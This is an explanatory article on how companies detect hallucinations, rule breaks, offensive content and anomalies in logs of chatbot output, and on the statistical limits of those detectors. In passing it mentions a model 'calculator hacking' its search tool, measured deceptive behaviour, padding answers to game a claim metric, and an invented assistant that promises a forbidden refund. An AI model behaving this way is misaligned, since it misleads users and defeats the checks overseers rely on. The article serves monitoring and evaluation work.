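# Detecting hallucinations, policy violations and offensive content in logs of AI output, and the limits of the method

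## What an AI log records and what counts as a failure

Many companies that run chatbots or other systems built on language models (programs that generate text in reply to a prompt) keep a log of what people asked and what the system answered. Staff can search the log for answers that were false, broke a rule, insulted somebody or departed from the system's normal behavior. A busy service produces far more answers than people can read, so companies do most of the searching with detectors, which are automatic methods that mark a logged response as probably bad.

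Model developers also work this way. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, describe how they sample conversations with real users to check whether a model responded appropriately and how often each kind of failure occurs. The failures such a check can find depend first on what the record contains.

### One record, field by field

The record below is invented. It comes from an online kitchenware shop whose assistant answers questions about orders.

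| Field | What it holds | In this record |
|---|---|---|
| Time and conversation number | When the exchange took place and which conversation it belongs to | 14 March 2026, 10:42; conversation 7731 |
| Model version | The exact model that answered | Requested: "assistant-large". Answered: "assistant-large-2026-02-11" |
| System instructions | Standing orders from the shop, which the customer does not see | Answer questions about orders and returns. Never promise a refund; pass refund requests to staff. |
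| User prompt | The customer's message | My kettle came on 2 February and it leaks. Can I still send it back? |
| Tool calls | Requests from the model to other software, with the results | Order lookup: kettle, £39, delivered 2 February 2026 |
| Retrieved context | Documents fetched and given to the model as a basis for its answer | Returns page: faulty goods, 12 months from delivery |
| Reasoning trace | Text the model writes while working towards its answer, often hidden from the user | Delivered 40 days ago. The kettle is faulty, so the longer period applies. |
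| Response | The answer the customer saw | Yes. You can return a faulty kettle within 24 months, and we will refund your £39 today. |
| Token probabilities | How likely the model rated each token (a word or piece of a word) as it wrote | "24": 0.46. Runner-up "12": 0.41 |
| User feedback | A rating or complaint | None |

A reviewer with the whole record can see two faults in the response. It gives a returns period of 24 months, but the retrieved returns page gives 12. It also promises a refund, which the shop's system instructions forbid. The reviewer needs the returns page to catch the first fault, because 24 months is a believable returns period, and the system instructions to catch the second, because promising a refund otherwise looks like good service.

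Few logs are this complete. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for the records software keeps about its own running. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which fields a record of a call to an AI model should have. It requires the type of operation and the provider, but only recommends the name of the model that answered, although one requested name can cover several dated versions that behave differently. System instructions, messages in both directions and the contents of tool calls are "opt-in", mainly because they are sensitive and bulky, so software that follows the standard leaves them out until a developer switches them on.

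The fuller list of fields in OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* has further gaps. The recommended minimum for each retrieved document is an identifier and a relevance score, which leaves out the text. If the shop edits its returns page in April, an investigator in May may be unable to tell what the model was given in March. The list has a field for the number of tokens the model used for reasoning, but no separate field for the reasoning itself, and none for token probabilities or the user's rating.

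Tools differ in what they record. AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models, records inputs and outputs by default, but developers can turn this off. One business may therefore have the full text, while another using the same model has little more than token counts.

### Four kinds of failure

**Hallucination.** A hallucination is a statement by a model that is false, or that the input or supplied documents contradict or do not support. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, sort hallucinations by what the response conflicts with, and give a logged example of each:

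- *Conflict with the input.* A user asked how to make amphetamines, and the model replied with a general description of the drug.
- *Conflict with the context*, which covers the earlier conversation, supplied documents and the rest of the answer. Asked for the price of a bat, a model set up the correct equation and then "simplified" it into one that did not follow. The 24 months in the kettle record also belong here.
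- *Conflict with facts.* A model denied that an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy that another gains when lifted to 100 metres. Leaving air resistance aside, the two energies are equal for objects of the same mass.

The amphetamine case shows how broadly the word "hallucination" can be used. The reply fails to answer the question, but it may contain nothing untrue, and some readers would call it a tactful refusal. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses a narrower definition, "plausible but false statements", and gives the example of a chatbot that offered three different titles for a researcher's dissertation, all wrong.

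The choice of definition changes the numbers a good deal. Ren and his co-authors found hallucinations in 251 of 800 answers, or 31.4%. Of these, 157 conflicted with facts, 85 with the input and 9 with the context. Counting only the conflicts with facts brings the rate down to 19.6%. People also disagree about individual cases: when three trained annotators labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement on whether an answer contained a hallucination came to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. (The answers came from models of 2023, so the rates say little about current ones.)

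A **policy violation** is a response that breaks a written rule set by the model's developer or by the business that deploys it. The kettle refund breaks one of the shop's own rules, so no general-purpose detector could identify the violation without the shop's instructions. Developers' rules are broader. The 19 categories that Sheahan and Carroll track at OpenAI include help with violent wrongdoing and biological risks, as well as less obvious faults such as promising to continue a task in the background.

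**Offensive content** is hateful, harassing, degrading or sexually explicit output, as defined by a stated category scheme. Labelling needs a scheme because people use these words too loosely in ordinary speech. In *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues gave language models written definitions and asked them to classify messages. Under these definitions, hate is content that expresses or promotes hatred of people for their race, caste, nationality, religion, ethnicity, gender, disability or sexual orientation. Hatred of any other group is harassment, and the example given is chess players. If the shop's assistant told a customer that old people are too stupid to work a kettle, the answer would count as harassment and not as hate, because age is not on the list. The scheme also has categories for violence and self-harm, which include dangerous material that may offend nobody.

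**Anomalous answer.** An anomalous answer differs markedly from the system's usual behaviour, whether or not a rule covers the difference. Suppose the shop's assistant normally writes two or three sentences in English, then answers a delivery question with a long essay in Portuguese. The answer is a sign that something has gone wrong, even if every claim in it is true. In a real case that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", GPT-5.1 Thinking learned to call its search tool superficially, as if it were a calculator, according to Sheahan and Carroll. OpenAI now tracks this as a separate category. Anomalies commonly become categories once someone notices and names them, and a detector can then look for them directly.

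A response can fall under more than one of the four headings. The kettle response is both a hallucination and a policy violation, and each fault needs its own repair, since correcting the returns period would leave the forbidden promise in place. The number of faults will therefore exceed the number of bad responses, and readers of a failure rate need to know which number the rate is based on.

### Searching afterwards and blocking beforehand

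Log-based detection starts after the user has received the answer. A filter checks the prompt, the response or both while the user waits, and can withhold or replace the answer. The same classifier can do either job. For instance, developers can use OpenAI's moderation service as a filter, but Zheng and colleagues ran it on past conversations.

Detection has a slightly different meaning in the research literature. The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) classes a method as detection if it finds a hallucination after it occurs, as mitigation if it improves or trims the output, and as prevention if it changes the data or training beforehand. "After it occurs" means after the model has generated the text, so a filter can detect a hallucination before anybody reads it.

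A filter has to decide quickly, usually from the current conversation alone. A search of the log can take hours, use a slower and more expensive model, look up sources and compare one answer with thousands of others, but it cannot protect the person who already received the answer. If a filter is already running, the answers that reached users contain only the failures that got past it, so a failure rate computed from them describes the model and filter together.

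### How good is a detector?

Four quantities describe how a detector performs on a log. Prevalence is the share of all responses that are bad. Recall is the share of bad responses that the detector flags. The false positive rate is the share of good responses that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged responses that are bad.

Take a log of 10,000 answers, of which 100 are bad, and a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate.

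| | Bad answers | Good answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| All | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The detector flags 90 of the 100 bad answers and 5% of the 9,900 good ones, which is 495. Precision is therefore 90 / 585, or about 15%, so a reviewer who opens the flagged answers will find nothing wrong in about 85% of them.

This surprises people who meet it for the first time, because 90% and 5% sound like the figures of a good detector. The trouble is that good answers outnumber bad ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate on the good answers yields more flags than a high success rate on the bad ones. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

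precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

The same detector has a precision of 67% on a log where 10% of answers are bad, but less than 2% where 0.1% are bad. Precision measured on a test set that is half bad answers is therefore a poor guide to precision on ordinary traffic. Lowering the false positive rate helps more than raising recall. Cutting that rate from 5% to 1% raises precision in the original example to 48%, whereas perfect recall would raise it only to 17%.

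Accuracy, the share of all answers that the detector classifies correctly, is a poor guide here. This detector is about 95% accurate, but one that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate and find no failures, because only 1% of the answers are bad. The share of flagged answers, 5.85%, also overstates the failure rate and must be corrected to estimate it.

### Two public logs

Companies rarely let outsiders see their logs, because users' conversations are private and often commercially valuable. Much of the published research on real conversations therefore relies on two collections that researchers gathered by offering free access to chatbots.

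LMSYS-Chat-1M contains one million conversations from April to August 2023. Zheng and colleagues collected them on a free website where visitors could chat with one model or compare two side by side without registering. Visitors consented by accepting the site's terms of use. The conversations came from about 210,000 IP addresses and cover 25 models. The models are unevenly represented, with 490,712 conversations for the open model Vicuna-13B and 7,304 for GPT-4. Each record has a conversation number, the model's name, the text, the detected language and the output of OpenAI's moderation service, but no user ratings. The researchers tried to remove personal information and kept unsafe conversations so that others could study them. The moderation service flagged about 5% of conversations, but this is not a failure rate for the models, because one flagged message marks the whole conversation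 and that message may be the user's.

The researchers themselves say that most visitors were hobbyists and researchers who wanted to try the latest models. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026), which analyses the 777,453 English conversations, describes them as evaluation sessions, with adversarial and explicit prompts concentrated near the start.

WildChat began in April 2023, when its creators offered free use of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Users needed no account, but according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), the page asked them twice to consent to the collection and public release of their conversations. The first release runs to May 2024 and contains about a million conversations. A larger version, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, runs to the end of July 2025 and contains 4.74 million.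 WildChat's records are more detailed than those of LMSYS-Chat-1M and include the time of each response, the user's country, a scrambled internet address that helps to link conversations, and results from two moderation tools. The page also accepted empty messages, and in some records the model replies to one as if it contained a question.

Free, anonymous access probably affected who used WildChat. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that it attracted people with less money, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to test the limits with prohibited content. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat users had similar habits to Copilot's heaviest users. By the end of the periods they studied, simple factual look-ups made up 49.2% of tasks on Copilot and 16.6% in WildChat.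 They also found that many later WildChat prompts followed identical templates, as if a program had sent them, and they excluded everything from September 2024 onwards from their main analysis.

WildChat can still be informative about other systems. Sheahan and Carroll took roughly 100,000 of its conversations, had five recent OpenAI models write a new final answer to each, and graded the answers with a judge model (a language model prompted to assess another model's response). The resulting failure rates differed from OpenAI's estimates from its own private logs by a factor of 3.6 on average, which is close enough to separate common failures from rare ones. Errors were about 37 times larger in six categories tied to agentic work, in which a model uses tools and carries out many steps by itself, than in the other categories. WildChat has very few conversations of that kind.

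## Checking logged claims against documents and the web

A reviewer can catch the false returns period in the kettle answer by opening the returns page. Software can do the same for thousands of logged answers. Because one answer may contain both true and false statements, many automatic fact-checkers break it into single claims and look for evidence on each.

### From an answer to a score

Two research projects established the approach. FActScore, by Min and colleagues (2023), splits a model's biography of a person into short statements of one fact each and reports the share that Wikipedia supports. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues (2024), searches Google for evidence instead, which lets it check answers on many more subjects. It also rewrites each statement to make sense on its own.

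Suppose a customer asks the kitchenware shop about a kettle called the Brindle 2. The assistant's reply is invented, like the shop:

> The Brindle 2 is a lovely kettle. It holds 1.7 litres and has a removable limescale filter. It comes with a three-year guarantee, and the company has made kettles in Sheffield since 1962.

A checker would work through the reply as follows:

1. Split the reply into claims. There are five, counting the remark that the kettle is lovely.
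2. Rewrite each claim so that a reader needs nothing else to understand it. "It" becomes "the Brindle 2", and "the company" becomes "Brindle, the maker of the kettle".
3. Drop opinions. Nobody can verify that a kettle is lovely, so four claims remain.
4. Search for evidence on each claim, in the documents stored in the log, in the company's own files or on the web.
5. Judge whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or leaves it undecided.
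6. Combine the verdicts into a score for the reply.

| Claim | Evidence found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Brindle 2 holds 1.7 litres | Product page: capacity 1.7 litres | Supported |
| The Brindle 2 has a removable limescale filter | Product page: filter lifts out for cleaning | Supported |
| The Brindle 2 comes with a three-year guarantee | Maker's guarantee leaflet: two years | Contradicted |
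| Brindle has made kettles in Sheffield since 1962 | Nothing on the company's history | Undecided |

The evidence supports two of the four claims, contradicts one and leaves one undecided. A FActScore-style support score is therefore 50%, and the error rate is 25%. The undecided claim accounts for the difference, because only the support score counts it as a failure. A company that only checks whether the reply contains any error will mark the whole reply as bad.

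Newer checkers keep these steps but leave more of the work to a capable model that can browse the web. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety-testing document released with the model, describes a checker built on the reasoning model o3. One run of o3 lists the factual claims in a response that are relevant to the prompt. Other runs receive the claims in batches of ten, browse the web and mark each claim true, false or unsure. These runs also receive the original prompt and the full response, so they can notice if a claim lost its meaning when it was separated from the rest.

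OpenAI tried this checker on FActScore's biography questions and on LongFact, which was published with SAFE and asks for detailed answers about particular things or broad concepts. Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, reports error rates of 1.0% for GPT-5 and 5.7% for o3 on the FActScore questions. On the two halves of LongFact, the rates were 0.7% and 0.8% for GPT-5, and 4.5% and 5.1% for o3. FActScore's questions are about notable people, and a checker can usually find plenty of material on them.

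### Supported by the context, or true?

The choice of evidence in step 4 also determines which of two tests the checker runs, and an answer can pass one and fail the other. Checking against only the retrieved context from the log tests whether the answer follows from the documents the model had, while checking against independent evidence tests whether the answer is true.

For example, a customer asks whether the Brindle 2's lid can go in the dishwasher. The system retrieves the shop's product page, which lists the lid as dishwasher-safe, and the assistant says yes. But whoever wrote the page copied that line from a different kettle, and according to the maker's manual, the lid will warp. The answer is false even though it follows from the retrieved context, so if the shop runs only the context test, it will miss the error and customers will ruin their lids. A better model would not help,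 because the error is in the page. After correcting the page, the shop can use the document identifiers in the log to find every earlier answer that relied on it.

The opposite case, a true claim that the reference text doesn't support, is also common enough to matter. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a detail missing from the reference text. They point out that such additions can be accurate. A context test still flags them. Whether that is a nuisance depends on the product. A bank that has promised to answer only from approved documents may want to see every addition, true or not.

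The dishwasher answer and the 1797 detail both count as hallucinations under the broad definition, so a company that publishes a single hallucination rate should state which test it used.

The two tests also need different things from the log. The context test requires no searching, but it needs the text of the retrieved documents, and many logs hold only an identifier. The truth test doesn't need the retrieved context, but its reliability depends on the evidence it finds elsewhere. Alansari and Luqman conclude that checking by retrieval is "extremely sensitive to the quality of external knowledge". For instance, a web search won't show when the shop delivered a particular kettle, but the order lookup in the log will.

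### OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of a truth test on prompts representative of real ChatGPT conversations. The models could browse the web while answering. A grading model, also with web access, then extracted the claims from each answer and looked for major and minor factual errors. The test covered two reasoning models, o3 and its successor gpt-5-thinking, and two faster ones, GPT-4o and its successor gpt-5-main. OpenAI charted the results:

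| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

The first percentage is a share of all claims and includes minor errors, while the second is the share of responses with at least one major error.

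The figures for o3 show how much the measures can differ. If 7.7 correct claims make up 87.3% of the average response, the response has about 8.8 claims, of which about 1.1 are wrong. If those errors were scattered at random over responses of equal length, about 70% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart gives 22.0%. Part of the gap arises because minor errors do not count towards the response figure. Another part probably arises because a model that misunderstands a question tends to get several things wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer responses. The published figures are not enough to separate the two effects.

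Even at the same claim error rate, the share of bad responses can vary with how the errors are clustered. Suppose 100 responses contain ten claims each, and 50 of those 1,000 claims are wrong, all of them major errors. The claim error rate is 5%. If all the errors are in five responses, 5% of responses are bad, but if each is in a different response, 50% are.

The measures can rank models differently. o3 had a slightly lower share of incorrect claims than GPT-4o but a slightly higher share of responses with a major error. Users who act on a whole answer will probably care more about the response measure, but it penalises long answers because each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. A model can improve its score on the claim measure by padding its answers with safe, obvious facts.

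The choice of prompts matters at least as much as the choice of measure. In the same system card, gpt-5-thinking without web access gave wrong answers to 40% of the short factual questions in SimpleQA.

To check the grader, OpenAI had people independently judge claims that the grader had extracted. They agreed with the grader on 75% of the claims. OpenAI then inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to correctly identify more errors than the people did, which OpenAI took as a reason to trust the grader.

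People checking unfamiliar facts get tired and miss things, so agreement with them is not the same as accuracy. The 75% agreement rate is also difficult to interpret without knowing how many of the sampled claims were false. If the grader and the people had each called 10% of claims false at random, they would have agreed 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Either the sample had a higher share of doubtful claims than ordinary answers do, or the grader and the people applied quite different standards. The comparison covered only claims that the grader had extracted, so it could not reveal any that the grader had missed.

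**Later measurements.** OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published that December for GPT-5.2, uses the same two measures on production-like prompts. It reports that GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as its predecessors or slightly better. With browsing, fewer than 1% of its claims were wrong in each of five areas:

- business and marketing research
- finance and tax
- law and regulation
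- academic essays
- current events

Aigazine, an AI news site, gives the overall figures as 0.8% of claims and 5.8% of responses. It also gives new figures for GPT-5 Thinking, at 1.1% of claims and 7.3% of responses.

GPT-5 Thinking's claim error rate in December was about a quarter of its August rate, while its response error rate was 50% higher. A change in the model alone is unlikely to explain both. OpenAI probably changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counts claims, and if so, the August and December figures are not directly comparable. When it launched GPT-5.2, OpenAI explained that claim-level rates are far lower than response-level rates because most responses contain many claims. It also warned that the models that detect errors may make errors themselves.

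In 2026 OpenAI's published tests moved towards deliberately difficult prompts:

| Model and date | Prompts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May | Medicine, law and finance; conversations that users had flagged for factual errors | 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on the first set; 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on the second |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | Fact-heavy conversations; user-flagged conversations; medicine, law and finance | Error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on all three sets |
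| GPT-6 Astra, September | User-flagged conversations | "Substantially fewer" errors than GPT-5.6 Sol |

The May results come from Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%*. For August, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports the share of incorrect claims and the share of responses with any factual error, whereas the 2025 cards counted only responses with major errors. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) omits the share of incorrect claims and instead measures whether a new answer contains any error and whether it repeats the specific error the user reported.

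According to both documents, their figures are not error rates for ordinary ChatGPT use, so neither updates the 4.5% figure from 2025. A 60% reduction on hard prompts shows that the newer model is better at those prompts, but it does not measure how many wrong answers ChatGPT gives on a typical day. User-flagged conversations have a further bias because they are cases where an earlier model failed. If the older model in a comparison produced some of the flagged errors, the newer one starts with an advantage. Users also flag only the errors they notice.

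OpenAI can estimate rates on ordinary traffic before a release. For the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), it took the method that Sheahan and Carroll used on WildChat and applied it to recent conversations with its own users. It reported the results for disallowed content and deceptive behaviour, but the card's baseline evaluations include no general test of factual accuracy.

The repeated-error test is easy for a smaller business to copy. The kitchenware shop could save every question that led to a justified complaint and ask each new version of its assistant those questions before release. The test would show whether known mistakes had come back, but not how many others remained.

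### Where claim checking goes wrong

Mistakes in the first step, splitting a reply into claims, make all the later steps unreliable. If the checker takes "the company" in the Brindle reply to mean the shop, it will look up the wrong firm and may return a confident verdict on a claim the reply never made. A careless splitter can also drop qualifiers, shortening "The maker says the filter lasts a year" to "the filter lasts a year", which may be false even if the maker did say it.

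The error rate also depends on how many claims the reply is split into. The sentence about Sheffield contains at least two facts, the place and the date. If a checker counts them separately, the reply has five claims instead of four, and the one contradicted claim gives an error rate of 20% instead of 25%. Companies should therefore use the same splitting method every month if they compare results over time.

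A checker that takes claims one at a time will miss some faults. Suppose the assistant tells a customer that the shop accepts returns for 12 months but leaves out that this applies only to faulty goods. The returns page may support every word, so the checker will pass the answer, but the customer will come away with a false belief. To catch the omission, the checker has to assess separately whether the answer left out something the customer needed.

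For obscure subjects, such as a small firm's history, the search may find nothing. Both true and false claims are then left undecided, and the company has to choose how to count them. If a checker finds support for 900 out of 1,000 claims, contradicts 30 and cannot decide 70, the real error rate could be anywhere from 3% to 10%, even if every verdict is correct. Publishing that range, or at least the number of undecided claims, is more honest than picking one end.

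Several web pages that agree may still be weak evidence for a claim, because websites copy from each other and some of the copied text may come from a language model. On obscure subjects, five matching pages may come from one mistaken source.

**Grader error.** A grader can also misread good evidence. False alarms inflate the measured failure rate, especially as models improve and real errors become rarer. Companies can correct for this if they have measured how often the grader fails correct claims and how often it passes false ones, which is one reason to have people check a sample of the claims it passed as well as those it failed.

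Mistakes shared by the model and the grader are harder to correct. When both can browse, they may find the same wrong page, and the model's error is then counted in the statistics as a supported claim. It helps somewhat to tell the grader to look beyond the pages the model cited and to prefer the most direct source available, such as a manufacturer's manual over a retailer's summary.

### Facts that changed after the answer

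Unlike a live fact-check, a check of logged answers can go wrong because the facts have changed since the answer was given. Suppose a shop's assistant correctly tells a customer in March that a kettle costs £39, and the shop raises the price to £45 in April. A checker that runs in May finds £45 on the website and marks the March answer as false. If the assistant had wrongly said £45 in March, the same checker would have passed it. The same can happen with opening hours, office-holders, software versions and laws, and the risk grows with the time between the answer and the check.

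Because sources can change after an answer is given, the checker takes the date of the exchange from the log and adds it to the claim, so that "the kettle costs £39" becomes "on 14 March 2026 the kettle cost £39". It then accepts only evidence that applied on that day, such as a saved copy of the page, an archived web page or a law's amendment history. The checker uses the date of the model's answer, not the date of its training. If the price had changed in February, a model that repeated the January price in March would still have been wrong, even if its training data had been accurate when collected.

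The checker has to work out which period the evidence describes, and a web page's publication date alone may not show this. An article from May may correctly report what was true in March, and a page from 2024 may still be accurate. This makes each check slower and leaves more claims undecided, since public web archives often lack the page as it stood on the day in question.

A company can avoid much of the trouble with its own documents by saving what the model retrieved. A service that gives 50,000 answers a day, each drawing on five documents of 10 kilobytes, would add about 2.5 gigabytes a day, or 0.9 terabytes a year. It can save most of that space by storing each version of a document once and recording in the log which version the model received. Administration is likely to take more work than storage, because somebody has to decide how long to keep old versions, who may read them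 and what to do when a document contains personal data that the company must delete.

Web evidence is harder to preserve because the company does not know in advance which pages a checker will need. The company can check a sample of answers on the day they are given and save the pages used as evidence. This leaves less time for pages to change before the check, though some still may, and the company pays for searches on answers that nobody has complained about.

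Sometimes a company needs to check an answer against both dates. The shop can judge the assistant's performance by whether an answer was true when the customer received it, but it also needs to know whether the answer is still true to decide whether to contact the customer. For example, an answer from March that called the Brindle 2 kettle safe may have been reasonable at the time, but if the maker has since recalled the kettle, the customer still needs to hear about the recall.

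## Detecting hallucinations without outside evidence

If the shop's log had kept only an identifier for the returns page and somebody later deleted the page, a checker could no longer compare the 24 months in the kettle answer with the shop's policy. A web search would be unlikely to show what one small shop promised in March. Three kinds of detectors can still work on such an answer. They use the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the model's other answers to the same prompt, or another model's knowledge.

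| Family | Sign of a hallucination | What the log must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Several different words were about equally likely | The probabilities, or the full prompt and answer so that somebody can recompute them |
| Repeated sampling | New answers to the same prompt disagree | Everything the model received, and its exact version |
| Judge models | Another model marks the answer as false | The question and the answer |

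### Token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software picks one. In the kettle record, "24" had a probability of 0.46 and "12" had 0.41, so the model came close to giving the right period. A reviewer can see that the two probabilities were close without seeing the returns page.

Word probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether it was true. Two words with nearly equal probabilities are often both acceptable, as "lovely" and "handsome" might be in a description of a kettle. A false word can also have a high probability, for instance because many web pages repeat the same mistake.

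Averaging token probabilities over the whole answer hides much of the useful information. Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, 29 of them with a probability of 0.99 and one, the false number, with 0.46. The geometric mean is 0.965, which looks like high confidence. Perplexity, a common measure of how predictable a text is, uses the same kind of average.

*HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) uses the sequence of token probabilities instead. For each token, the detector takes the log-probabilities of the chosen token and its 19 most likely alternatives. It adds five figures calculated from them, such as the chosen token's rank and how evenly the probability is spread over the alternatives. A small recurrent network then processes these values token by token, both forwards and backwards. The detector averages the network's signal over the 15% of steps where it is strongest and converts the average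 into a probability that the answer contains a hallucination.

The researchers sorted existing collections of labelled answers into ten groups, five of which test reasoning. They trained HALT on about 60,000 answers from four of the other five groups and tested it on all ten. Their main measure is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and sound answers. An F1 score combines precision and recall in one figure.

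| Method | Macro-F1 on all test answers |
|---|---|
| HALT, with probabilities from Llama 3.1-8B | 67.0 |
| Lettuce, a detector that reads the text | 64.0 |
| HALT, with probabilities from Qwen 2.5-7B | 62.7 |
| Text classifier trained on HALT's data | 61.9 |
| Random guesses weighted by how common each label is | 50.7 |
| Perplexity | 34.0 |
| The same label for every answer | 32.7 |

HALT did much better than perplexity and slightly better than Lettuce, which has about 30 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). But it scored only 16 points above random guessing. Its scores by group ranged from 47.7 on computer code to 76.9 on world knowledge.

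**Each model needs its own detector** because models differ in how they spread probability over words. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama detector to Qwen's probabilities, its score fell from 67.0 to 54.0. The Qwen detector's score fell from 62.7 to 51 on Llama's probabilities, about the level of random guessing. Training a detector takes minutes on a single graphics processor, and the same labelled answers can be reused. A company whose provider replaces the model every few months has to retrain the detector each time, or at least check that the old one still works.

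HALT scored 59.3 when given only the chosen token's probability, so detection is somewhat less accurate if the log stores only that probability. Storing 20 numbers per token takes about 16 kilobytes for a 200-token answer, at four bytes a number. A service with 50,000 such answers a day would add 0.8 gigabytes a day.

If the probabilities are missing, an investigator can run the stored prompt and answer back through a model and record the probability it assigns to each token. Shapiro and colleagues obtained their benchmark results this way, mostly with text that other models had written. The method therefore also works when the company has no access to the original model, but the score then measures how unlikely the answer is under a different model. In *Mycelium*, a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, Belikova and Rykov (2026) advise disclosing such a substitution because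 it changes what the detector measures.

Other researchers have had less success with token probabilities. On RAGTruth, a collection of answers based on supplied documents, HALT's AUROC was 0.71. (AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.) In *PARALLAX*, Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) got 0.52 on the same collection with a classifier that used summary statistics of the log-probabilities, such as the mean, minimum and slope. *PARALLAX* found that average log-probability was almost the same for hallucinated and sound answers, because the model gave the wrong tokens high probabilities too. The tests used different models, and HALT had trained on part of RAGTruth, so the gap does not prove that HALT did better because it used the sequence of probabilities. The *PARALLAX* result does show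 that simple summaries of the probabilities are unlikely to help a company much.

### Repeated sampling

Language models usually pick tokens partly at random, so they can answer the same prompt differently each time. The answers should agree if the model has learned a fact well, but will often differ if it is guessing.

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) generates several new answers to the prompt and measures how far they differ from the original answer. One version uses a small language model to decide whether each new answer contradicts the original. SelfCheckGPT needs neither token probabilities nor outside documents, so it works with models that a company can reach only through a provider's service.

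Farquhar and colleagues published a different measure, semantic entropy, in 2024. It groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that "24 months" and "two years" count as the same answer. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. This avoids a weakness of token probabilities, since, as *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) explains, different wordings of one correct answer make a model look uncertain when it is not. The score is the entropy of the groups:

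H = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

Here p(c) is the share of answers in group c. With natural logarithms the result is in units called nats. Suppose the shop puts the question about the leaking kettle to its assistant ten more times:

| Return periods in the ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|
| Ten different periods | 2.30 |
| Six say 24 months, three say 12, one says 6 | 0.90 |
| All ten say 12 months, which is true | 0 |
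| All ten say 24 months, which is false | 0 |

The 0.90 is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.1 × ln 0.1). From it the shop can tell that the assistant's answer is unreliable, but not which period is right. In this case, the largest group is wrong.

If all ten answers wrongly say 24 months, the method misses the error. The score is the same as for ten correct answers, so the shop has no reason to look further. This could easily happen if, for example, most shops in the training data offered 24 months.

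Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied such mistakes, calling a wrong answer self-consistent if 15 further samples all had the same meaning. On two sets of quiz and science questions and four models, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied between samples. For self-consistent errors it was between 0.36 and 0.54, which is at best about as good as guessing (0.5) and often worse. Scores below 0.5 are expected because a self-consistent error looks perfectly certain, while some correct answers vary between samples.

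Tan and colleagues also compared nine models ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more. If newer models follow the same pattern, repeated sampling will catch a shrinking share of their errors.

Using a second model helps because models often make different mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues fed a small Qwen model's answers to the large Llama model and trained a simple classifier on the Llama model's internal activity. Its AUROC on self-consistent errors was 0.87, compared with 0.83 for a classifier trained on the Qwen model's own activity. Logs rarely contain a model's internal activity, but anyone with the stored text can run it through an open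 model.

**Newer tests.** Shapiro and colleagues set their own results beside published AUROC figures for the two sampling methods:

| Task | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | HALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a passage, asked in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Single questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| One-sentence news summaries (XSum) | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

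Of SelfCheckGPT, HALT and semantic entropy, SelfCheckGPT does best on conversations and summaries but much worse than HALT on single questions. Semantic entropy is never the best. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested SelfCheckGPT with twelve models on HaluBench, a set of questions from several fields, and its average AUROC was only 0.56. Because results vary so much between tasks, a good result on one task is weak evidence of how well a method will work on a particular company's log.

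Sampling methods replay a logged exchange to generate extra answers. They need 5 to 20 per prompt, according to *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026). At ten per prompt, a service with 50,000 answers a day would have to generate another 500,000, so most companies would apply the method only to a sample or to answers flagged by a detector that needs less computation.

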